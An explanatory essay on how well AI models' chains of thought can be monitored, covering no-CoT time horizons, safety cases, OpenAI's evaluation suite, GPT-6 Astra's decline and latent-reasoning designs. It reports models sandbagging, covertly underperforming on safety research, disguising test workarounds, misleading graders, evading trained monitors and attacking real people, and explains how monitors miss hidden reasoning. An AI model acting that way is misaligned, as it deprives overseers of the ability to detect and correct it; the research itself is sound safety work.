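The same progress can look steady or explosive, depending on the scale. Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizon has doubled every few months. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon to put it on a roughly linear scale. Comparing capability with monitorability is harder still. If a model's successor gains 14 points on Epoch's index while its monitorability, measured by g-mean², falls from 0.80 to 0.75, there is no way to convert between the two measures to tell which change is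 larger.

Time horizons partly avoid this problem because they can express written and unwritten reasoning in the same unit. Researchers have begun to measure the horizon for unwritten reasoning, called the no-CoT time horizon. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a company's best model has a horizon of 16 hours when it reasons in writing, doubling every 4 months, and a no-CoT horizon of 4 minutes, doubling every 8 months. Suppose also that a certain harmful task would take a skilled person 30 minutes.

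| Months from now | Horizon with written reasoning | No-CoT horizon | No-CoT horizon as a share of the written one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 4 minutes | 1/240 |
| 8 | 64 hours | 8 minutes | 1/480 |
| 16 | 256 hours | 16 minutes | 1/960 |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 32 minutes | 1/1,920 |

After two years, the unwritten share has fallen eightfold. On this measure checking is in a better position, because more of what the model can do depends on text that a monitor can read. But the no-CoT horizon has grown from 4 minutes to 32, passing the 30-minute harmful task after about 23 months. The model can now complete that task slightly more than half the time without writing down any of its reasoning.

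The two measures can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose the no-CoT horizon starts at 4 seconds and doubles every 3 months, reaching about 17 minutes after two years. The unwritten share has quadrupled, but the harmful task is still longer than the horizon.

For any particular harm, the threshold is the more useful measure, because it shows whether the model can do the task involved without leaving a readable trace. The model's skill at 1,000-hour projects doesn't affect that. The ratio is more useful for judging how much of a model's total ability a monitor could see. That share does grow in the first example, because the model would still have to use text for projects that would take a person half a year.

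The threshold is hard to determine. A horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, but a safety team would worry about a catastrophic task long before a model could do it half the time. Harmful actions can also come to require less reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. For example, an agent that already pays a company's invoices could steal by changing an account number, while one without access to the company's bank account would have to plan the theft.

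Estimates of when a model will cross a threshold are also less reliable than estimates of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the invented no-CoT horizon would put the crossing anywhere from about 14 to 33 months away. If the same error affected both horizons, their ratio would not change.

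The example also exposes a gap in the argument. The last premise compares checkers with problem-solving in general, but the conclusion depends on how they compare with unwritten reasoning. Suppose a method for reading the model's internals can follow reasoning up to some length, and that length doubles every 6 months. Over two years it grows 16-fold, while the written horizon grows 64-fold and the unwritten one 8-fold. The method would fall behind the model's overall ability but still catch up with its unwritten reasoning.

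### A safety case in two parts

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, shows how a developer could use a threshold. A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will probably not cause a catastrophe. The easiest kind to make is an inability case, which says that the system isn't capable enough. Developers have mostly relied on this kind, but it stops working as models improve. Schulz proposes keeping part of it by splitting the argument in two:

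1. Without its CoT, the model cannot cause the catastrophe.
2. If the CoT makes the catastrophe possible, a monitor will detect the reasoning involved.

One example is the risk that a model copies itself out of the developer's servers. For the first part, the developer would run its usual tests for this ability while preventing the model from writing out intermediate steps. For the second, it would show that a monitor reliably flags reasoning about an escape.

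For this to work, the developer needs to show only that the model cannot do the dangerous reasoning without the monitor catching it. The CoT doesn't have to be completely faithful. It can contain irrelevant passages, and the model can do harmless work internally. Many of the unfaithful CoTs in the hint experiments would not violate this requirement.

The first part depends entirely on a threshold. In the invented example, it would fail by month 23, even though the unwritten share would be smaller than ever. A better monitor of the text could not prevent this, because the dangerous reasoning would no longer be written down.

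Schulz describes two ways the test could mislead a developer. It could overestimate what the model can do without writing out its reasoning if the model works through the problem in its final answer. It could also underestimate this ability, because models can sometimes use meaningless filler text for extra computation, and a test that forbids all text before the answer may miss what they could do with it in use. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Underestimates are more dangerous. If the true no-CoT horizon in the example were 8 minutes instead of 4, the model would cross the threshold after about 15 months, eight months sooner than expected.

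During wide deployment, AI systems do most of the monitoring. If only these monitors can understand the deployed system's reasoning, the developer may have to resort to what Schulz calls a deference case, in which people trust an AI system's judgement that another system is safe. This is the hardest of the four kinds of safety case that Schulz describes.

The monitor also has to work when a model tries to evade it. Schulz argues that for a widely used model, developers should test this by giving the model every kind of help that a prompt could provide, since it may come across such help in its work. Experiments have shown that with enough training against a monitor, a model can learn to evade it completely. A developer would therefore have to estimate whether ordinary training had put comparable pressure on the CoT, and Schulz considers how to do this rigorously an open problem.

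Each such argument covers one kind of harm. Schulz writes that if a model could cause a catastrophe by a route that involves no monitorable reasoning, the developer needs a separate safety case for that route, one that cannot rely on CoT monitoring.

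## What monitoring studies found in 2025 and 2026

Until late 2025 there were few evaluations of monitorability, and researchers used different methods. In December 2025 OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments in total, that it could repeat on each new model. The first results were fairly reassuring. By September 2026 the suite showed a clear decline in monitorability in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

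### Three types of test

To judge whether a monitor is right, researchers have to know what the model did. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues use three types of test to determine this.

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and measures whether the model's answers change. In Health Queries, the model predicts a diagnosis from a patient's records. One variant takes out a section of the records, such as the laboratory results, and then puts it back. Another adds the patient's own opinion of what is wrong. If the answers shift, the added material must have caused it, and the monitor should find signs of that influence in the reasoning. The researchers always tell the monitor that the model saw the added material, even when it didn't, so the monitor can't tell from its instructions whether it did.

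A process test uses problems with only a few possible routes to the answer. One physics problem is to find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its average lifetime and the distance it travels before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve it. A model that gets the answer right has almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should be able to find it in the text. Wrong answers can't be used, because the model may have chosen a valid route and then made an arithmetic mistake, so process tests measure only recall.

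An outcome-property test looks for something that can be confirmed or ruled out from the model's output. In Impossible Coding Tasks, the model has to write a program that is shorter or faster than should be possible for a working program. If the program passes its tests, the model must have cheated. In Flaky Tools, a tool or a vital piece of information is missing, and the model can either admit this or pretend to have finished. ShadeArena gives an agent an ordinary job and a harmful side task, and the monitor has to spot the side task without seeing the instruction to do it.

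### The first results

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and measured its performance with g-mean², on which random guessing scores 0.25. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions and final answers did moderately well. One that saw only the chain of thought did much better. Monitors that saw the actions, answers and chain of thought generally did best.

A monitor that sees more does not always do better, though. In its own training runs, OpenAI found a few cases where text in a model's final response misled the monitor. The model had probably written that text to get a better grade from the system scoring its answers.

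The advantage of monitoring the CoT also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable CoT of the models tested, but its actions were relatively easy to monitor. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three models from other developers, which may be partly because every monitor was an OpenAI model. The comparison left out Gemini and the newer Claude models because their developers released only summaries of the reasoning.

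Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons for a long time can roughly match a large model that reasons briefly, so developers can choose between them. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about 100 and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model at a higher reasoning effort was often much easier to monitor, but it used more compute and was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

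Researchers can also get more text to monitor by asking follow-up questions. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it questions such as whether it had done "something sketchy", and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. Monitorability increased, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The follow-up answers alone helped less than the reasoning behind them.

Two of the weak spots involved behaviour that takes little thought. In Scruples, a model judges whether the author of a real-life anecdote was in the wrong, and in some versions the user gives an opinion first. The monitor had great difficulty telling when the model was merely trying to please the user. In Flaky Tools, where the model only has to lie about having done the job, Guan and colleagues found cheating that didn't show in the chain of thought. In the other outcome-property tests, the apparent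 misses they examined seemed to come from wrong labels. This is roughly what Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts, since a model doesn't need working memory to tell a simple lie.

### Reinforcement learning and a misleading drop

Korbak and colleagues had warned that further reinforcement learning could make CoTs drift away from readable English. Guan and colleagues checked this on two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly levelled off, though it dipped considerably in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. The scores largely followed CoT length. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning at this scale did not materially reduce monitorability. Two runs cannot show what would happen at a much larger scale, as OpenAI acknowledged at the time.

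o3's scores did fall in three of the simpler intervention tests. In two of them the model had probably just started writing less. The third drop, in a test of sandbagging, turned out to be a statistical artefact. This test warns the model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons, and checks whether it then gets questions wrong on purpose. Late in training the warning had almost no effect on o3, so there was hardly any sandbagging left to detect.

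The original scoring method treated any increase in wrong answers as a real effect of the warning, even when the increase was probably chance. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 9 of 30 attempts without the warning and in 10 of 30 with it. By the formula for adjusted recall, at least one of those 10 wrong answers must be due to the warning, so a monitor that correctly reports no sandbagging gets a score of 0 because it flagged none of them.

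Guan, Wang and colleagues fixed this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) by splitting the attempts. They use 60% of them (18 of the 30 in each version) to decide whether the effect is large enough to be real, and score the monitor on the other 12. Using the same attempts for both steps would favour questions where luck had exaggerated the effect. With the new method, too few questions qualified after about step 600 of the training run to report any score, and the apparent decline disappeared.

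### GPT-6 Astra's scores

In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the suite's datasets. It committed to reporting results for future frontier models as long as CoT monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy, and added scores to the system cards of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Before testing Astra, it added three environments and switched to a newer monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's scores can't be compared directly with those from December 2025. It is more useful to compare them with the scores of Sol, the previous model.

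OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored lower than Sol at most chain-of-thought (CoT) lengths when the monitor saw only the CoT. Astra also scored lower when the monitor saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors its models in practice, but higher when the monitor saw only actions and answers. Monitors with access to the CoT still did substantially better than those without it.

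A chain-of-thought (CoT) score can fall because the model writes less or because what it writes is less informative. OpenAI separated these causes by comparing CoTs of similar length. Most of the decline came from shorter CoTs, in which Astra often left out or played down the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. In ShadeArena, Impossible Coding Tasks and the missing-records version of Health Queries, the gap largely disappeared when Astra wrote more.

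The gap did not close everywhere. In the version of Health Queries that included the patient's opinion, the opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the CoT gave a medical rationale that appeared independent of it. Scores also stayed lower in the Destructive Actions environment. In short CoTs on the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the limit. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but does not consider it clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

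At the medium reasoning setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. Astra's shorter reasoning explains much of the decline, but the decline remains in real use, where a monitor has to work with whatever Astra writes. A developer could recover much of the loss by making Astra reason for longer, but would have to pay for more computing.

In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the decline as more worrying because it is concentrated in tests where a model might have reason to hide its thoughts, such as those involving destructive actions, harmful side tasks and health advice. OpenAI's length comparison weakens this argument for ShadeArena and the missing-records test, but does not fully answer it, because a model with something to hide might also write less.

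The higher scores for monitoring actions are only partly good news. In two tests, including the one with the patient's opinion, Astra's final answers mentioned the added material more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement. In ShadeArena, Astra scored better because it was worse than Sol at hiding its actions, and OpenAI found no sign that it was trying any less to hide them. Some of the other gains came from the monitor's errors in reading Sol. In one environment, the difference came mostly from two missed cases.

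### Better behaved, or caught less often

Some figures support Pachocki's judgement that Astra is better aligned than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol had received.

Flags count only detected misbehaviour. In a hypothetical example, Sol seriously misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 cases, while Astra gets 40 flags. If the monitor catches the same share of Astra's misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it catches only half, Astra misbehaved 80 times. The monitor's recall, the share of misbehaviour it catches, would have to fall from 80% to 40% for there to be no improvement. Such a large fall seems unlikely for a monitor that also sees the model's actions, but a smaller one could make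 the improvement look bigger than it is.

OpenAI has other evidence, mainly behavioural tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries and keeps to the task it was given. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures does not establish that Astra is reliable across settings, partly because the model may notice that it is being tested. Mowshowitz argues that weaker chains of thought undermine the results that rely on reading Astra's reasoning, but accepts that they do not invalidate behavioural tests in the same way. In a follow-up, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz adds that some of the apparently better behaviour may itself be a warning sign.

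Deliberate underperformance is particularly hard to catch. OpenAI concedes in the system card that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In November 2026 the company published a study of covert underperformance on safety research. Astra did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A monitor looking for sabotage can search for a forbidden action, such as a deleted file or a changed test, but a model that does a worse job than it could may take no such action. Its record can then look the same as that of a less capable model working at full capability.

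### The British trends report

UK AISI tested Astra before its release, measuring properties that make monitoring easier or harder rather than running the OpenAI suite, and found a change in the same direction. In the results published with the system card, Astra's no-CoT time horizon on mathematics problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra was also much better at following instructions about what to write in its CoT.

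UK AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that outsiders rely on were missing. If that continued after release, an outside organisation could be unable to see much of the reasoning, even if the raw reasoning stayed readable.

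On 2 December 2026 the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which draws on its tests of several developers' models. The report describes monitorability weakening, in some cases faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gave the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written reasoning, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes.

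The two sets of figures differ, but both show a more than sixfold increase. UK AISI cautioned in September that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its result. The test also covers competition mathematics, and a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily plan 40 minutes of sabotage the same way. The figure therefore does not show that Astra has crossed the threshold in Schulz's two-part safety case, but it leaves a developer much less room to argue that it hasn't.

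The report also shows that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, but still struggled to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. It gives no figure for how often models omit content unprompted in ordinary use. When OpenAI and UK AISI told models to evade monitoring, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, although a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught nearly all of Astra's sabotage.

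UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Reading the reasoning after an incident

Investigators also use CoTs to work out why something went wrong. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident, the hack that METR also investigated. OpenAI has since tightened controls on training and evaluation, and it now monitors the full record of Astra's internal work, including the CoT.

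A log of commands can show which servers an agent broke into and in what order, but it is much less likely to show whether the agent knew the servers belonged to somebody else or thought they were part of an exercise. The agent's chain of thought may show this, which affects the remedy. A confused agent might need clearer instructions, whereas one that knew and carried on has a more serious problem.

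An incident in UK AISI's own testing shows how this evidence can mislead. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, against real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications.

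Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It evidently had the relevant information but did not act on it, although these CoTs, taken at face value, describe an honest mistake. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model has written that nobody real is involved.

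So an investigator needs more than the chain of thought. Järviniemi and colleagues could test the stated reason by rerunning the scenario and questioning the model. A monitor with a few seconds to approve or block an action can't do that.

### How far to trust the scores

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. Those decisions would then depend heavily on the evaluations, which have several weaknesses.

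Some of the labels are wrong or debatable. The impossible coding tasks are labeled on the assumption that no working program can meet the limits on length or speed. If a capable model finds an unusually short program that works, the test counts this honest solution as a cheat and penalizes the monitor for not flagging it. Better models will probably do this more often, so their scores could fall for a reason unrelated to their CoTs. In ShadeArena, monitors often flagged agents that had attempted the harmful side task and failed, and the scoring treated these flags as false alarms. Guan and colleagues filtered out some of these cases as a short-term solution.

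Human reviewers found more such errors in Astra's results. In a test of whether an agent gets permission before acting, most of the apparent misses came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, or from approval that the user gave later in the conversation, which a monitor reading only the CoT couldn't see.

Intervention tests make models hard to compare. The score covers only the questions on which a hint affected the model's answer, and the same hint may affect one model but not another, so two models' scores on the same test can be based on different questions. If Astra resists a hint that regularly fooled Sol, the questions that remain in Astra's score may be the ones where the hint's influence is subtlest.

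These problems are a reason to be careful about the size of Astra's decline, but less of a reason to doubt that it happened. Scores fell across most environments at the medium setting, OpenAI checked many results by hand, and the main cause, shorter and emptier CoTs, is easy to measure without a monitor. UK AISI's tests, which avoid most of these scoring problems, also found that Astra had become better at things that could help it escape monitoring. For the September system card, the institute did not test whether Astra actually escapes monitors, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

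It is harder to tell what the scores mean for real misbehaviour, because many of the tests involve none. A monitor that detects a physics theorem in a CoT may not detect a plan to steal data. Guan and colleagues found some correlation between results on harmless tests and on tests of misbehaviour for the models they studied, but OpenAI treats it as an open question whether harmless tests predict real-world failures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

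This problem gets worse as models behave better, because the suite can measure whether a monitor catches cheating only if the model cheats. OpenAI does not report an outcome-property score when it has fewer than three positive cases. As models misbehave less often, developers will have to rely more on tests of harmless behaviour, or on instructing models to misbehave.

There is some evidence that the suite can detect a loss of monitorability. Guan and colleagues trained two models, each about the size of o4-mini, to write less revealing CoTs. One learned to do this in general, and its average score dropped sharply. They penalized the other only for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations and hardly changed overall. The researchers suspect the penalty had little effect because those topics seldom came up in training. But the result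 also means that a narrow loss of monitorability could go unnoticed if no test covers it.

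## Reasoning that a model does without writing it down

A model can become harder to monitor if training makes its text less revealing, or if it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads only text misses any reasoning done entirely in the model's activations, so it matters how much reasoning a model can do this way and how fast that amount is growing.

### How many steps fit into one pass

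An ordinary Transformer with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in a row, one per layer, however long the prompt is. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it runs a million layer computations (100 × 10,000), but most of them run in parallel. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for any earlier token, so each step in a chain moves up one layer, and the chain reaches the top layer after 100 steps.

The limit applies to steps in a row, not to the total amount of work. Someone who multiplies 8,734 by 6,892 on paper does four small multiplications and three additions, one after another. The four products don't depend on each other, so a network could compute all of them at once, add them in two pairs, and then add the two sums. That makes three rounds instead of seven steps, though each round may take several layers.

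Other problems have no such shortcut. Suppose a program applies a hash function to a number, then to the result, and so on 150 times. A hash function is designed so that nobody can predict its output without running it. If each round takes at least one layer, a 100-layer model cannot finish in one pass. It has to write down an intermediate result as a token, then read that token as input for another pass through the 100 layers.

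Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a measure for this limit in 2026, which they call opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes it as the longest path through a model's computation that avoids any "interpretable bottleneck". If CoT tokens count as interpretable and activations don't, an ordinary 100-layer model has a depth of about 100, however much it writes. A model that runs some of its layers more than once has a greater depth:

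depth = L + (r − 1) × k

Here L is the number of layers, k is the number of layers in the loop, and r is how many times the loop runs. If a 100-layer model runs 50 of its layers twice, its depth is 100 + 1 × 50 = 150.

The measure counts a token as readable even when the text around it makes no sense to a person. It also doesn't show how well a model uses its layers. Two models with 100 layers have the same depth, but one may be able to solve far harder problems in a single pass, which researchers can only find out by testing them.

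### How researchers estimate a no-CoT horizon

The tests use questions for which researchers know or can estimate how long a person would take. The model must answer at once. Researchers then fit a curve to its successes and failures, which in its simplest form is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and s sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the no-CoT time horizon.

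*Think Fast*, a 2026 study, applied this method to models going back to 2019. Its public test suite has 31 benchmarks with short answers and six that require longer output, such as a program. The researchers weighted each benchmark equally and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes. Extrapolating from the trend through April 2026, they predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

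Astra came out in September 2026 and may already have reached the second of those marks.

| Model | Test | No-CoT horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | *Think Fast*, short answers | 3.0 minutes | 0.84 to 62 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI, mathematics | 3.6 minutes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, mathematics | 30.9 minutes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | *Think Fast*, short answers, plus ten assumed failures | 18.7 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

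The last row comes from a follow-up to *Think Fast*, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which puts the true figure at probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate depends heavily on an assumption, because the data don't show where a model would begin to fail when it gets nearly everything right. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Fitting the curve to the real short-answer results alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

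The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, of tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the horizon was 43 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra scored near the maximum, the estimate was 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because those were the tasks Astra did best.

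One reader objected that the assumption had no evidence behind it. The researchers replied that Astra still did badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku (31%) and the number puzzle KenKen (15%), so it would be surprising if it could do a two-day task without writing out its reasoning. That is a reasonable guess, but it means the upper end of the range depends largely on what the researchers thought plausible. They acknowledge that the suite needs longer tasks.

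GPT-5.5's range is wide enough to contain all of Astra's, so the horizons alone don't prove that anything changed. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and the average gain was 19.5 percentage points. On two sets of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 28% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1% on ARC-AGI-2, while Astra scored 92% and 55%. In a test that required up to ten lookups in a row, each depending on the one before, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%. Astra got a different instruction, which helped stop it from reasoning in writing, but the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much.

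Contamination, which UK AISI had warned about, is harder to rule out. In the *Think Fast* suite, Astra's horizon on competition mathematics alone was about 24 minutes, close to the institute's figure, but that agreement would mean little if both sets contain leaked problems. The suite's benchmarks are public too. Still, leaked answers would have to be very widespread to explain gains across so many kinds of task, so a large increase seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

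The horizon can also be too low. The researchers gave Astra extra tokens that contained no information, only a count from one upwards. With 500 of them, its score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. The tokens gave the model more room to work in parallel, which may be why they helped, although it may also have responded to being told that it had extra space. Because they came with the question, they didn't let the model carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Ten such tokens lowered Astra's score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points. Schulz had warned that a safety case could underestimate a model if its tests left out this kind of help, and for mathematics that now looks like a practical concern.

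### Better prediction, more unwritten reasoning

Horizons could be growing because developers build deeper models, but there is a more ordinary cause. Pretraining lowers a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gives each of them a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

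Lowering a model's perplexity may require it to do more unwritten reasoning, because people leave so much of their own reasoning out of what they write. For example, a news report might give a company's revenue as 80 million euros and its profit as 12 million, then mention a margin of 15% without showing the division. A model that can do the division without writing it down will predict "15" better than one that can't, and pretraining rewards this kind of improvement across an enormous number of texts.

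In a November 2026 study, OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought (CoT). It also examined later stages of training, including how they affect models' ability to control what they write. OpenAI treated the ability to reason without a CoT as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

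The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It collects evidence that a model's perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with its capability without chain of thought (no-CoT) after further training. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published perplexity scores. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how those scores relate to its models' no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done.

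The post is a compilation that draws partly on OpenAI's work, so the two aren't independent evidence. The correlation also doesn't establish what causes the gain in unwritten reasoning. Developers usually lower perplexity by building larger models and training them on more text, and larger models often have more layers. Some of the gain could come from the extra depth rather than from better prediction.

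The distinction may not matter much to developers, who pursue lower perplexity because it tends to make a model better at almost everything. They can therefore make a model better at reasoning silently without intending to. A developer can avoid the damage from direct supervision of the CoT by not grading the text, but keeping the no-CoT horizon from growing might require giving up a major source of progress.

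These results support the premise that part of the gain in problem-solving comes from reasoning that models don't write down. Pachocki had already reported that better pretraining made OpenAI's models much smarter without written reasoning, and the November study links that impression to something developers routinely measure. This doesn't necessarily mean the unwritten share is growing, because better pretraining also helps models reason in writing.

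A model that can reason without writing doesn't necessarily stop writing its reasoning down. DeepSeek-R1 kept deliberating in writing after its answer was already predictable from its activations, so OpenAI has good reason to call no-CoT capability an imperfect proxy. With a longer no-CoT horizon, we can no longer be sure that the model had to write something down, and monitoring depends on the model's habit of doing so.

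### Recurrent depth

Developers can also add steps with recurrent depth, which runs layers of the model in a loop. The layers use the same parameters on every run, so the model gets deeper without getting larger.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a small model of this kind for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It had 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, of which two took in the text, four formed a loop, and two produced the output. Running the loop 32 times gave a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of runs could be changed after training, and more runs improved the model's results on reasoning benchmarks, in some cases dramatically. The method does not require specialised training data, although this model's training text leaned towards code and mathematics and included worked solutions. The paper lists as an advantage that the method may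 capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, but this also makes the method a problem for monitoring.

Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, writes that running some of a model's layers more than once can make models considerably more efficient. Running 50 of 100 layers twice takes about 50% more computing per token, so the saving is relative to a larger model. A looped model may match one with many more parameters, and it may also need fewer tokens to reach an answer.

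This kind of model still produces a token at the end of each pass, however many times the loop runs, and its next pass starts from text that a person can read.

### Reasoning in activations alone

In fully latent reasoning, the model skips that step and feeds the numbers from its top layer straight back into the bottom one, without choosing a token. Researchers often call this neuralese. Hao and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (late 2024). The model got 34% of school mathematics problems right with latent reasoning and 43% with an ordinary CoT. On a logic task that required searching through many possible paths, it got 97% with latent reasoning and 77.5% with a CoT. Hao and colleagues suggest that the activations can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain has to commit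 to one.

The two designs have very different effects on serial depth:

| Design, with 100 layers | Longest chain of steps between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 100 |
| 50 layers run twice | 150 |
| 50 layers run 20 times | 1,050 |
| Activations fed back through 1,000 passes | 100,000 |

An ordinary model can also reach 100,000 steps, but it has to write 1,000 tokens to do so, while the latent model doesn't have to write any.

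Running 50 layers 20 times takes about as much computing as ten and a half ordinary passes, enough for an ordinary model to write ten tokens, so looping doesn't obviously take less computing than writing. Its advantage is that each loop passes on thousands of numbers, while a token carries at most about 17 bits, so the model doesn't have to reduce what it has worked out to a word. The main obstacle is training, because models have plenty of human text to imitate but no examples of good activations.

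### The reaction to Astra's design

In early September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, 董's summary of that report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, said that OpenAI was limiting the number of loops to keep the chain of thought visible, and that other leading laboratories were discussing the technique. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber claimed that his 2015 paper already contained the basic idea.

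Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the story, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reported in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Greenblatt accepted that Astra's hidden reasoning appeared limited, but feared that developers would scale it up until a model reasoned almost entirely in its activations. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and the investigation relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought and would have been much harder without them.

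Others reacted similarly. Buck Shlegeris pointed out that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Alex Mallen expected that models which reasoned this way for long enough would learn concepts that people don't have, and that a company would then lose a lot by going back to models that think in words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the design was "potentially reckless".

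Pachocki responded on X within hours, writing that "the depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki said the aim of the post was to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting". Kahn reports that other OpenAI researchers also accused The Information of causing undue alarm. Pachocki still expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on the architecture. Researchers still disagree about how much the architecture contributed to Astra's lower monitorability.

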